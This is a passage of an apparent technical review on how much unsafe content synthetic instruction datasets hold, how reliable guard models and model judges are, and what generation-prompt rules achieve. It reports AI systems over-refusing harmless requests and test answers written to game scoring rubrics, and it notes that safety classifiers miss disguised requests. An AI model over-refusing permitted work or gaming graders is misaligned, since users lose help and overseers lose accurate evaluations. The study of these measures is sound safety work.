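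If 6.7 percent of the advice flagged in SynthQuestions were unsafe, that would be about 2,400 answers, with a confidence interval of 1,100 to 5,800. Adding the 7,050 flags in other categories gives nearly 9,500 examples, a little under 1 percent of the dataset. This estimate is very rough because it assumes that all the other flags are correct and that the guard model missed nothing, and it applies one clinician's findings about medicine to law and finance. It still suggests that ignoring specialized advice leaves out a meaningful amount of harm, and that counting all the flagged advice as unsafe overstates the total several times over.

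A larger expert review would narrow the range, though experts don't always agree on what is safe. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also looked at medical answers that clinicians had compared in pairs. The clinicians' agreement on which answer was safer was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The fivefold difference between the unsafe rates of SynthQuestions and Magpie-Air in the first table partly reflects the use of different guard models. The same model wrote the instructions for both datasets, but Llama Guard 3, which was used for SynthQuestions, has categories for defamation and elections that are absent from the Magpie figures. These two categories make up about a third of the SynthQuestions flags outside specialized advice. On the ten shared categories, again leaving out specialized advice,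 the rates are 0.46 percent for SynthQuestions and about 0.17 percent for each Magpie dataset. The two versions of Llama Guard may also apply the shared categories differently.

The choice of guard model can matter more than the choice of dataset. *NodeSyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating test prompts, reports how often three unnamed guard models found violations on self-harm prompts:

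| Guard model | Human-written prompts | Ordinary synthetic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| B | 2.08% | 4.16% |
| C | 0.60% | 0.56% |

For the same synthetic prompts, the highest rate is 22 times the lowest. Guard models A and B gave the synthetic prompts a higher rate than the human-written ones, while C gave them a slightly lower one. These prompts were for testing models rather than training them, but guard models could easily disagree about training data too. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), four classifiers labeled the same 7.94 million training images, and the share they labeled unsafe ranged from 1.21 percent with LlavaGuard to 12.76 percent with Llama Guard 3.

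Even with a single guard model, differences between the datasets would affect the rate of unsafe content found. SynthQuestions draws mainly on FineWeb, which has a large share of pages on sensitive topics, while Magpie uses no source pages and Tulu includes safety data. Examples also differ in length, and a longer example contains more text that the guard model could flag. SynthQuestions averages about 800 tokens per turn, nearly twice as many as Magpie-Air, and 70 percent of SmolTalk is multi-turn conversations.

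A fair comparison would use one guard model and the same categories on random samples from each dataset, excluding data that is deliberately about safety. Djuhera and colleagues come closest because they used the same guard model for both mixtures, but they included Tulu's safety data in the total.

### Other languages and agent data

These audits cover mostly English text. Djuhera and colleagues found that 95 percent of Tulu and 99 percent of SmolTalk are in English, and did not report a separate flagged rate for the rest. Zhu and colleagues discarded conversations in other languages when they prepared their demonstrations.

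Developers often have less information about safety data in other languages. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examined the documentation of published safety datasets, divided into 25 language slices. The datasets for languages with few resources were smaller and less thoroughly verified. The audit did not measure how much of the data is unsafe. It recommends that developers report on each language separately, which would also help with general instruction data.

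Labels may also be less reliable. The multilingual dataset in *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs each harmful prompt with a similar harmless one. A check on a sample agreed with 91 percent of the "harmful" labels but only 65 percent of the "benign" ones. The dataset includes harmful prompts on purpose, so these figures don't measure leftover unsafe content. But if about a third of the "benign" labels are doubtful, a developer who reuses those prompts as ordinary instructions could unknowingly include harmful requests. The dataset's developers say the check falls short of a full human calibration and suggest that users have native speakers review some of the labels.

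Unsafe content may be harder to detect in agent data, in which a model calls tools or carries out actions. Whether an action is harmful can depend on what the tool does and whose files or accounts it affects, and a guard model that reads only the text may not have that information. None of the audits of Magpie, SynthQuestions, Tulu and SmolTalk gives a separate rate of unsafe content for agent data.

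### Separating instructions from responses

Xu and colleagues report a single rate for examples with harmful instructions, harmful responses or both. A dataset with a refusal to every flagged request could therefore have the same rate as one with a compliant answer to every flagged request.

The joint rate also can't show whether Magpie's instructions are riskier than its responses, as the missing chat template would suggest. A developer could test this by running the guard model twice, once on the instruction alone and once on the response with the instruction as context. Examples that fail only the first check would mostly be refusals or safe answers to risky questions, and those that fail only the second would be harmless questions with dangerous answers. The extra pass would take little compute and let the developer keep useful refusals while removing harmful answers.

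## How far the safety classifiers can be trusted

The audits flagged 0.7 to 4.3 percent of examples, using guard models that miss some unsafe examples and flag some safe ones. A developer who knows how often each error happens can correct for both, but the published error rates come from test sets that don't look much like ordinary instruction data.

### Correcting a flagged rate

Suppose a share p of a dataset is truly unsafe. A guard model with recall r and false-positive rate a correctly flags r·p of the dataset and wrongly flags a·(1 − p), so

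flagged rate = r·p + a·(1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Llama Guard 2 flagged 0.65 percent of Magpie-Pro as unsafe. Its error rates on that data are unknown, so the error rates in this table are illustrative. Each cell gives the true rate of unsafe content implied by one combination of error rates.

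| Recall | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.84% | 0.51% |
| 60% | 0.92% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 0.61% | 0.17% |

If the guard model has a recall of 60 percent, the true rate of unsafe examples is near 0.25 percent if it wrongly flags 5 in a thousand safe examples, and near 0.92 percent if it wrongly flags 1 in a thousand. This small difference matters because safe examples far outnumber unsafe ones. A benchmark with a few hundred harmless items can't measure a false-positive rate that precisely.

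### Error rates on benchmarks

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran four guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of six public benchmarks, half of them harmful. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a new guard model and compares the recall of many existing ones on six sets of prompts and five sets of responses.

| Guard model | False-positive rate (Hu) | Recall (Hu) | Recall on prompts (*RealGuard*) | Recall on responses (*RealGuard*) |
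| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 65.5% | 63.4% | 53.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | – | – | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 72.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 49.8% | – | – |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 83.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | – | – | 94.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | – | – | 78.0% | 74.2% |

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the strict setting counts as unsafe and the loose setting counts as safe. The results here may overstate how well WildGuard and Aegis perform, because each classifier's training data overlaps with one benchmark.

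All the guard models with separate figures for prompts and responses had lower recall on responses. Recall on responses matters more for instruction data, because the student model learns mainly from them.

The guard models with higher recall also tend to flag more harmless text. In the *Exstill* (2026) tests, Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8 percent of harmless content, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) similarly reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 seldom flag harmless prompts that look harmful, but do worse than other guard models on benchmarks that mix harmful and harmless items.

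These false-positive rates can't go directly into the correction formula. With Hu's error rates for Llama Guard 3 and the SynthQuestions flagged rate of 4.32 percent, the formula gives a true rate of −0.8 percent, which is impossible. The guard model must have a lower false-positive rate on SynthQuestions than on Hu's items. This makes sense because some of the benchmarks use harmless items that resemble harmful ones, while most instruction data is clearly harmless.

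### Where recall is lowest

Recall can also be much lower than in the table. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 test in which Patronus AI found that Llama Guard 3 performed poorly on toxic and unsafe text unlike its training data. Patronus used a small subset of the samples in eight datasets. Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on all the unsafe samples and found an average recall of 31.4 percent for Llama Guard 3 and 26.0 percent for Llama Guard 2.

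Those averages are a bit unfair to Llama Guard. Several of the datasets consist of toxic comments, which may be merely rude, and three are in Ukrainian, Thai or Portuguese. But recall was also low on the three datasets closest to chat data:

| Dataset | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 23.2% | 27.3% |
| BeaverTails | 59.2% | 52.7% |
| Salad-Data | 16.1% | 29.4% |

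The audits relied on these two guard models, so a recall of 30 percent on the audited datasets seems about as plausible as 60 percent.

A guard model can miss nearly all of one type of harm. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the largest ShieldGemma model flagged 0 to 6 percent of misinformation prompts, depending on the language. Zheng, Ji and colleagues note in *RSafe* (2025) that ShieldGemma's training covered only four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. ShieldGemma failed to flag a request for help secretly living in someone else's building, which fits none of these categories.

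A classifier's recall on a dataset is therefore an average of its recall on each kind of harm, weighted by how common that kind is in the dataset. Benchmarks contain a lot of hate speech, violence and crime, whereas the main risk in Magpie or SynthQuestions may be bad advice. Detecting bad advice can require factual knowledge, such as the correct dose of a medicine. *RealGuard* includes an example in which its guard model passed an answer that wrongly assured a user that a medicine could not be fatal, then generated a fluent explanation of why the answer was harmless.

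Safety classifiers are even less reliable on disguised requests. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama Guard's F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.87 on plainly worded prompts to 0.61 on adversarial ones. In some collections of harmful prompts written to seem innocent, Llama Guard 2 has flagged fewer than a fifth. Ordinary synthetic instruction data isn't written to evade detection, so these results are more relevant to mixtures such as Tulu, which include prompts from real users and deliberate attacks.

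### Model judges compared with people

Developers also use general-purpose models as judges, to label data and to check guard models. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with those of paid native speakers of six languages on whether the outputs of four models were harmful. The four were a base model and three versions of it that had been trained further.

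| Model | Harmful, according to people | Harmful, according to GPT-4 | Agreement | Share of human-marked harm that GPT-4 caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 56.7% | 30.8% | 66.8% | 48% |
| After preference training | 38.3% | 22.3% | 75.3% | 47% |
| After fine-tuning and preference training | 30.5% | 14.4% | 79.7% | 40% |
| After fine-tuning | 25.6% | 11.2% | 81.8% | 36% |

The last column is calculated from the other three and is approximate because the GPT-4 figures are averages over several random samples. For the base model, GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed on 33.2 percent of outputs, and the annotators marked 25.9 percentage points more outputs as harmful than GPT-4 did. So only the annotators marked about 29.5 percent of outputs as harmful, only GPT-4 marked about 3.7 percent, and both marked about 27.1 percent.

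Agreement with people is a poor measure of a safety classifier when most outputs are safe. In a dataset with 1 percent unsafe examples, a judge that called everything safe would agree with people 99 percent of the time. Aakanksha and colleagues describe GPT-4's agreement with people as high, but it rose from 67 to 82 percent as the models became safer, even though GPT-4 caught a smaller share of the harmful outputs.

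GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order as the annotators. A judge with low recall can still be useful for comparing two generation methods if it misses about the same share of harmful content in both.

Model judges have improved a lot since then, at least on benchmarks. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 benchmark items without seeing the existing labels. Their agreement with those labels, corrected for chance, was 0.89 and 0.87 out of 1. GPT-4's results on the base model in 2024 work out to about 0.37. But the two tests differ in difficulty. Hu's items were in English, about half were harmful, and the judges had each benchmark's policy in front of them. In the 2024 study, people and GPT-4 judged six languages, and some of the harms depended on local culture.

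*RealGuard* compared its judge, Qwen3.5-27B, with human reviewers, and they agreed on 93.5 percent of 155 labels for response harmfulness. But the judge worked mainly from a guard model's written explanation of its decision, so the test doesn't show how well the judge would find harm by itself.

Judges also do worse on some questions than others. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's answers to specific questions about 200 prompts with the most common answer among six people. The model always agreed with the people about whether a prompt was framed as fiction. On whether a prompt asked for step-by-step instructions, it agreed 76 percent of the time, and in all 43 of its errors it answered yes when the people's most common answer was no.

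In the same test, the model failed to return a usable answer for eight prompts, often because it offered support or urged the user to seek help. All eight were among the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as harmful and about self-harm. The failure rate was 36 percent in that group, compared with 4 percent overall. A pipeline that treats a missing label as "safe" would let those prompts through, so developers should check failed labels separately.

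Judges still have trouble with expert subjects. In the medical audit by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, both judges missed half of the unsafe recommendations. The sample was tiny, but this kind of error is the most likely to remain in a general instruction dataset. Recent judges probably recognize most obvious harm, but there is much less reason to trust them on whether advice is correct.

### What a filter leaves and what it removes

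If a developer deletes everything the guard model flags, the unsafe examples left behind, as a share of the original dataset, are

true rate × (1 − recall)

The residual unsafe rate is very slightly higher because filtering makes the dataset smaller. The safe examples that the filter wrongly removes make up (1 − true unsafe rate) × false-positive rate of the original dataset.

For a million examples with a flagged rate of 0.65 percent, the filter deletes 6,500. These are the results with a recall of 60 percent and the same two illustrative false-positive rates:

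| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe examples deleted | 5,500 | 1,500 |
| Safe examples deleted | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Unsafe examples left | 3,700 | 1,000 |

From the flagged rate alone, the developer can't tell which column applies.

The best guard model for filtering depends on how much worse it is to keep an unsafe example than to lose a safe one. Hu gives a formula for the average cost:

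cost = (1 − π) · FA + π · λ · Miss

where π is the share of harmful items, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is 1 minus the recall, and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false positive. With Hu's measured rates and 1 percent harmful items, WildGuard beats Llama Guard 3 only if a miss is at least 35 times as costly. That may sound like a lot, but replacing a safe synthetic example costs about a cent or less. For most developers a miss is probably worth far more than 35 times that, which favors a stricter guard model than one would choose for a chatbot, where each false positive annoys a user.

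The main argument against strict filtering is that its wrong removals aren't random. A strict filter could remove harmless text about minorities, as well as sound medical and legal answers. Two general-purpose models in Hu's study flagged a sentence in which someone describes coming out to their parents.

A guard model's confidence can help identify labels that are likely to be wrong. Hu set aside the half of the items on which each general-purpose model was least confident and measured the errors on the rest. For Qwen2.5-32B, the error rate fell from 13.6 to 4.4 percent. OLMo-2-7B was often wrong even when confident, and its error rate was still 24.7 percent. People can't read half of a million-example dataset, but a developer could have the generator rewrite the uncertain examples.

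Running a second guard model can also raise recall. If each model catches 60 percent of the unsafe examples and their misses are independent, together they miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss the same examples, they still miss 40 percent, and the second model adds only false positives.

### Shared blind spots

There is good reason to doubt that the misses are independent. *TRACE* (2026) lists the origins of common guard models. Meta built Llama Guard 2 on Llama 3, the same family that generated the Magpie data, and Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1 and 3.2. The first three generations of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma used HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, along with private data.

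Guard models are also trained on labels that depend on other guard models. *Aegis2.0* used a jury of three language models to label harmful responses in its training data, and its developers chose the jury and its prompts according to how closely the labels matched WildGuard's. To label PolyGuard's English training data, Kumar and colleagues combined judgments from Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o with existing labels, and used a large Llama model to settle conflicts. PolyGuard is therefore not a fully independent check on Llama Guard 3. It isn't just a copy, though, since its average recall in the repeated Patronus test was 77 to 81 percent, depending on the version.

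Agreement between such models is weak evidence that they are right. Lyu and Rahmani used one language model both as a direct judge and as the first step of a rule-based labeler. The two methods agreed on 350 of 443 pairs of responses, but they warn that some of this agreement may come from using the same model in both methods.

A guard model's recall may also be lower on synthetic data than on a benchmark full of obvious harm. An aligned model usually declines requests that it recognizes as harmful, so the unsafe examples it does write should tend to be those it failed to recognize, and a guard model with similar training may miss the same ones. In the Magpie-Pro example with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a drop in recall from 60 to 30 percent doubles the estimated true rate of unsafe examples, from 0.92 to 1.84 percent.

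The size of this effect in practice is unclear. Guard models are trained to classify, and a model may recognize harm when asked to look for it even if it overlooked that harm while writing. Shared training data also doesn't guarantee shared errors, since Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have quite different recall in Hu's test.

Developers can roughly estimate how many unsafe examples two guard models both miss by running models from different families and confirming their flags. If each model finds 600 truly unsafe examples and 450 of these are the same, the estimated total is 600 × 600 / 450, or 800, assuming the models' misses are independent. Together they have found 750, which suggests that about 50 remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by catching, marking and recapturing animals. If the models tend to miss the same examples, the true total is higher than 800, and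 the estimate doesn't account for unsafe examples that neither model can recognize.

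## What rules and content limits in the generation prompt achieve

Guard models miss some of the unsafe examples in a dataset, so developers also try to keep the generator from writing them. In the most direct test, a short list of rules almost eliminated unsafe answers to openly harmful requests and cut unsafe answers to disguised ones by about four fifths. There is much less evidence about ordinary instruction data, where bad advice is probably a bigger problem than help with crime.

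### How a constraint acts on the generator

Adding a set of rules R to the prompt changes the distribution from which the generator draws its response y to an instruction x, from π(y | x) to π(y | R, x). The rules only shift probabilities, so they can make an unsafe response rare but can't rule it out. The developer then usually saves x and y without R. A student model trained on these pairs learns to respond as if the rules were in its prompt, which researchers call context distillation.

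Constraints can act on different parts of an example, and they fail in different ways:

| Constraint | What it changes | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-level rules | The general caution of the text | The wording is vague, or the case is one the rules don't list |
| Topic lists and bans | The subjects of the instructions | A harmful request fits an allowed topic, or a ban removes useful material |
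| Fixed source texts | The subject and many of the facts | The source is harmful, or the generator adds an error |
| Instructions on how to answer sensitive requests | The form of the response | Nobody has recognized the request as sensitive |
| Checks between rounds | The next batch of instructions | The checking model misses the problem |

The effect of any prompt may also fade as the output gets longer. Xu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they extended Magpie to multi-turn conversations. The generator, especially the 8-billion-parameter model, sometimes stopped playing the user, so they added a system prompt to keep it in that role. A safety rule could fade in the same way when one request asks for twenty instructions, as Alpaca's did, but the tests below don't measure this.

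### The same model with and without rules

*STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training a model on its own reasoning about safety rules. One baseline is the original model with the rules in its prompt, which allows a direct comparison.

Their five safety rules, based on OpenAI's policies, cover illegal or unethical activity, instructions for weapons of mass destruction, creators' rights, private information, and sexual or gory content. Five general rules ask for informative, helpful, well-reasoned, thorough and balanced answers. The prompt also asks the model to check its planned answer against the rules before giving it. A guard model called MD-Judge then labeled the responses. These are the shares it found unsafe:

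| Model | Type of request | Without rules | With rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Openly harmful | 39.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | Disguised | 78.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Openly harmful | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Disguised | 79.2% | 16.2% |

The averages for disguised requests combine very different results. With the rules in the prompt, Qwen3-14B gave no unsafe responses on one of the six test sets but responded unsafely to about half the requests on another. The rules probably help most when the model can identify what the user is asking for.

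These figures describe answers to test requests, nearly all of them harmful, rather than the contents of a dataset. But Wu and colleagues also trained both models on responses written under the rules and tested them without the rules in the prompt. The trained models gave unsafe responses to 18.9 and 12.6 percent of the disguised requests, close to the rates for the prompted models, so training on the data preserved most of the benefit of the rules.

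The choice of generator still matters. Wu and colleagues gave the same rules to three larger models and trained DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B on each model's filtered responses. The student's unsafe rate on disguised requests ranged from 7.1 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the generator to 12.6 percent with Kimi-K2-Thinking.

Rules seem to do less when the harm is harder to recognize. The best evidence comes from a different task. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had models write scoring rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for the exact probability that a drug prevents an infection, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. A good rubric rewards pointing this out. A second model then writes an answer designed to score well, and the rubric fails if an answer with unsupported claims scores at least as high as an honest one.

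Qin and colleagues added a general instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. These are the failures on 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty:

| Generator | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 19 | 16 |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 | 22 |

Failures fell by about a quarter overall, from 65 to 48. Only the change for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant individually (p = 0.039), and it would not remain so after correcting for three comparisons. Each model also wrote only one rubric per task under each prompt, which is a noisy measure. When an older model, Opus 4.8, wrote six rubrics per task from an unchanged prompt, 27 of the 45 tasks had both failures and successes.

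More specific guidance worked much better. Rubrics based on a list of the claims that the evidence did and did not support had no failures on the same 45 tasks. A developer can't write such a list for each of a million examples, but could write one for a common type of question. The rubric test is only an analogy for instruction data, but it may be a better guide to specialized advice than the STAR-S results, because an unsupported claim is more like bad medical advice than like help for a criminal.

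### Datasets written from principles

The idea of generating a whole dataset from written principles is older. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built an assistant called Dromedary from fewer than 300 lines of human writing: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples. Under the first principle, the assistant should discourage illegal, immoral or harmful activity. Others concern candor, outdated knowledge and care with numbers.

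The generator was LLaMA-65B, a pre-trained model without safety training, so this work is a precursor to generating data with aligned models. For each instruction, the model wrote a short note on which principles applied and then an answer. Sun and colleagues removed the principles, examples and notes, then trained the same model on the remaining instruction-answer pairs.

The published scores measure the student, not the data. Sun and colleagues also report that the student did better than the original model did with the principles in its prompt. In a test that asks a model to pick the better of two answers, the student's accuracy on harmlessness was 91 percent, compared with 71 percent for the original LLaMA-65B, 76 percent for a LLaMA-65B trained on Alpaca-style data, and 95 percent for ChatGPT. The Alpaca comparison is the closest to a test with and without principles, since both projects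 started from the same 175 Self-Instruct seeds. But Alpaca's responses came from a different generator, and Dromedary's instructions included extra topics chosen for their difficulty. The test also only requires a model to pick the safer answer, which is easier than writing one.

Sun and colleagues left adding or removing individual principles to future work, so it is unclear which of the sixteen matter. They warn that developers can't foresee every situation and that principles can conflict. In early tests, Dromedary sometimes violated its own principles by making up information.

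The whole list also has to fit in every prompt, and with the worked examples it took up more than 1,700 tokens. Anthropic's Constitutional AI avoids this limit by applying the rules after the model has answered, when the model criticizes its response under one selected principle and then revises it. By 2023, Anthropic's list had at least 58 rules, according to Sun and colleagues. A long list covers more cases, but the model may check each response against only a few of the rules.

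### Telling the generator how to answer

A developer who knows that a request is harmful can tell the generator to refuse it. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put a sentence before each harmful prompt saying that it was harmful and that the model should refuse. They left harmless prompts unchanged. They had each model answer every prompt once, used Llama Guard 3 to remove the answers it classified as unsafe, and trained the model on the rest. The method assumes that a model can recognize a harmful request even when it would otherwise comply.

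Unlike most of these projects, this one measured unsafe content in the generated data. Lee and colleagues did not publish a flagged rate for the same harmful prompts without the instruction. The closest substitute is how the original models did on a test set from WildJailbreak, the collection that the training prompts also came from. All the figures are shares of responses that Llama Guard 3 flagged:

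| Model | Harmful test prompts, no instruction | Harmful training prompts, with instruction | Harmless training prompts, no instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.8% | 4.84% | 1.07% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1% | 3.29% | 0.93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 0.35% | 0.63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | 0.16% | 0.74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.6% | 12.86% | 11.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 53.2% | 2.93% | 2.69% |
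| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 49.7% | 0.48% | 0.81% |

The test prompts may be harder than the training prompts, so the first two columns probably exaggerate the effect. The effect still looks very large. Within each family, the larger models followed the instruction more reliably.

Three of the models were flagged less often on harmful prompts with the instruction than on harmless prompts without it. The Qwen3 flagged rates on harmless prompts are also close to those of the Magpie datasets. Once a generator refuses openly harmful requests, most of the remaining flags may come from ordinary questions, and some of those flags will be false positives.

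The main limitation for general-purpose data is that a developer must first identify the harmful prompts, and Magpie's prompts aren't labeled as harmful or harmless. A guard model could pick them out, but with a recall of 60 percent, it would miss 40 percent of the harmful prompts, and these would reach the generator without the instruction.

Lee and colleagues also scored the students by averaging their rates of harmful responses on three benchmarks and their refusal rate on harmless questions, so lower is better. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 19.6 percent before training to 4.5 percent after. When the same model was trained on its own filtered answers without the instruction, its score rose slightly to 21.3 percent.

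The two versions in that comparison used different filters, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the instruction itself. The version without the instruction kept a prompt only if all five sampled answers were safe. If the model answers a prompt safely 60 percent of the time, the chance of keeping it is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If the model answers safely 95 percent of the time, the chance is 77 percent. The filter therefore kept mostly prompts that the model already handled well. The choice of guard model for filtering made little difference. With WildGuard instead of Llama Guard 3, the Qwen3-8B student scored 5.1 percent.

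Lee and colleagues tried other versions of the instruction on Qwen3-0.6B. Putting it after the prompt worked about as well as putting it before. Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing made the student less safe. They suspect the extra steps weaken the instruction. The STAR-S prompt requires a much longer analysis and worked well on models with 14 billion parameters, so the problem may mainly affect very small models.

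*Safety Pretraining* gives the generator more detailed instructions for writing refusal dialogues. The assistant should acknowledge the request without judging the user, decline clearly, briefly explain why, offer an alternative where appropriate, and stay respectful. These rules don't prescribe exact wording, so refusals can vary with the request.

### Topic limits and fixed source texts

A topic limit affects what the generator writes about. Xu and colleagues ran Magpie with specialized system prompts to produce 150,000 extra instructions in mathematics, coding and reasoning. When they added these to 300,000 general examples, the student model's score on a grade-school mathematics test rose from 47.9 to 63.1 percent. The prompts evidently moved the data toward the chosen subjects, though some of the gain may come from having more data.

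A dataset limited to mathematics would have little room for dangerous advice. But a general assistant needs to know about health, law and money, so banning those subjects isn't practical. A ban also doesn't prevent harmful content in the subjects it allows, such as malicious code in a programming dataset.

Source texts can limit the facts in generated data as well as its subject, but they don't guarantee correct answers. In the medical training set MeditronFO, questions written from clinical guidelines still led to more unsafe answers than existing public questions did. The risk also depends on what the generator does with the source. In the experiment with harmful passages, aligned models produced harmful text far more often when translating a passage than when writing a new post on its topic. A developer with sensitive sources can therefore lower the risk by choosing tasks that don't reproduce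 the text.

*Safety Pretraining* describes detailed rules for rewriting sensitive web pages. The researchers read examples from the full range of safety scores, looked for recurring problems, and revised the prompt to address them. The final prompt requires the generator to add context before a sensitive idea, explain why the subject is sensitive, and make each sentence safe on its own. They used Llama-3.1-8B to produce about 100 billion tokens this way, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.

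The rule about single sentences is unusually concrete, so a reviewer can check whether the generator followed it. It is also demanding, because a passage that states a dangerous myth in one sentence and corrects it in the next would break it. Rewriting can also remove detail. In one published example, a caption for a historical photograph of a lynching becomes a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. The original gives the place and year, but the published part of the rewrite includes only that the picture is from a long time ago.

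Attacks meant to get harmful output succeeded 38.8 percent of the time with a standard model and 8.4 percent of the time with this project's student model. The difference reflects the combined effects of the rewritten pages, filtering, refusal dialogues, moral education texts and tags that mark harmful passages, so it is only weak evidence of what the rewriting rules achieve by themselves.

### Steering the next round of generation

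The generator in Self-Instruct sees only a few earlier examples at a time, so it can't detect when the dataset as a whole is drifting toward some subjects and neglecting others. *DATA ADVISOR* (2024) addresses this with a model that updates a summary of the dataset as new examples arrive. After each update, the model identifies a gap, and the generator writes new prompts to fill it.

The project used the loop to produce safety data, so a gap meant a missing type of harm, such as cyberbullying. The loop was designed to make the harmful requests more varied. A separate aligned model, Llama-2-Chat-7B, wrote the safe responses.

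The test compared 10,000 prompts from this loop with 10,000 from Self-Instruct. Both sets came from the same generator, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and had responses from the same model. Three plain 7-billion-parameter models then trained on each set, mixed with 9,000 general examples. These are the average gains in the share of safe responses, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Self-Instruct | *DATA ADVISOR* |
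| --- | --- | --- |
| CatQA | 41.5 | 51.6 |
| BeaverTails | 26.7 | 31.3 |

The students trained on data from the loop also scored 1.6 points higher on a general knowledge test. The published comparison of the data itself covers variety. About 92 percent of the eight-word sequences in the loop's prompts were distinct, compared with less than 42 percent for Self-Instruct. The loop clearly improved coverage, but the experiment doesn't test whether it can keep unsafe content out, because the prompts were supposed to be about harm.

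A developer of ordinary data could reverse the idea by using the checking model to detect, say, a growing share of questions about drug doses, then steering the next round away from them or asking for more careful answers. This would work for subjects that are easy to recognize, but it would do less about wrong answers, which the checking model would first have to detect. An error in the summary could also persist, because each update starts from the previous summary and the new examples.

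*DATA ADVISOR* argues for this kind of steering partly because filtering afterward wastes data, citing an earlier project that recommended discarding 83 percent of Alpaca. But the discarded examples cost little to generate. The stronger argument is that a filter can only remove examples, so it can't add any on topics that the generator covers poorly.

### What the constraints cost

Safety rules can make a generator refuse harmless requests. Wu and colleagues measured this on two sets of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. For DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, the average refusal rate was 12.9 percent with or without the rules. For Qwen3-14B, it rose from 6.0 to 14.8 percent. (The paper prints 23.3 percent as the second average, but that doesn't match the two figures behind it.)

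Rules about helpfulness limit this effect. Wu and colleagues found that prompts with only safety rules made models overcautious, so they tested removing the five general rules from the STAR-S training process. The student models' refusals of harmless questions rose from 11.6 to 15.9 percent for one model and from 14.1 to 18.7 percent for the other. Their safety on disguised requests barely changed, with reported drops of 0.6 and 0.04 percentage points. The second drop may be about 1.7 points, because the paper gives a starting score of 94.15 percent, but the scores on the six test sets behind it average 95.8 percent. In either case, the helpfulness rules do little to reduce safety, so developers have good reason to include them.

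Template refusals can do more damage. The DirectRefusal method adds the same reasoning text to existing refusals. In tests by Lee and colleagues, training on such data raised Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on harmless questions from 5.2 to 83.6 percent, and Qwen3-8B's from 0.4 to 37.6 percent. After training on refusals that the models had reasoned through and written themselves, the rates were 6.4 and 1.2 percent. The datasets also differed in size and source, so the fixed wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that stock apologies make student models refuse more harmless requests.

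Rules can also lead to answers that are safe but not very useful. On a test of common misconceptions, Dromedary answered truthfully 74 percent of the time before its last training stage, compared with 57 percent for LLaMA-65B. But only 57 percent of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 53 percent of LLaMA-65B's, so most of the gain came from answers that avoided false claims without saying much. Sun and colleagues noticed that the answers were too short and added the last stage to encourage longer ones, which raised the share of truthful and informative answers to 61 percent.

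Even when a rule removes only unsafe answers, it can change the mix of safe ones. Lee and colleagues describe this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the generator's own distribution π gives a safe response with probability α, then for any distribution r that contains only safe responses,

KL(r ‖ π) = −log α + KL(r ‖ π⁺)

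where π⁺ is what remains of π after the unsafe responses are gone. The first term is the unavoidable price of having only safe responses. The second is zero only if r keeps the safe responses in their original proportions.

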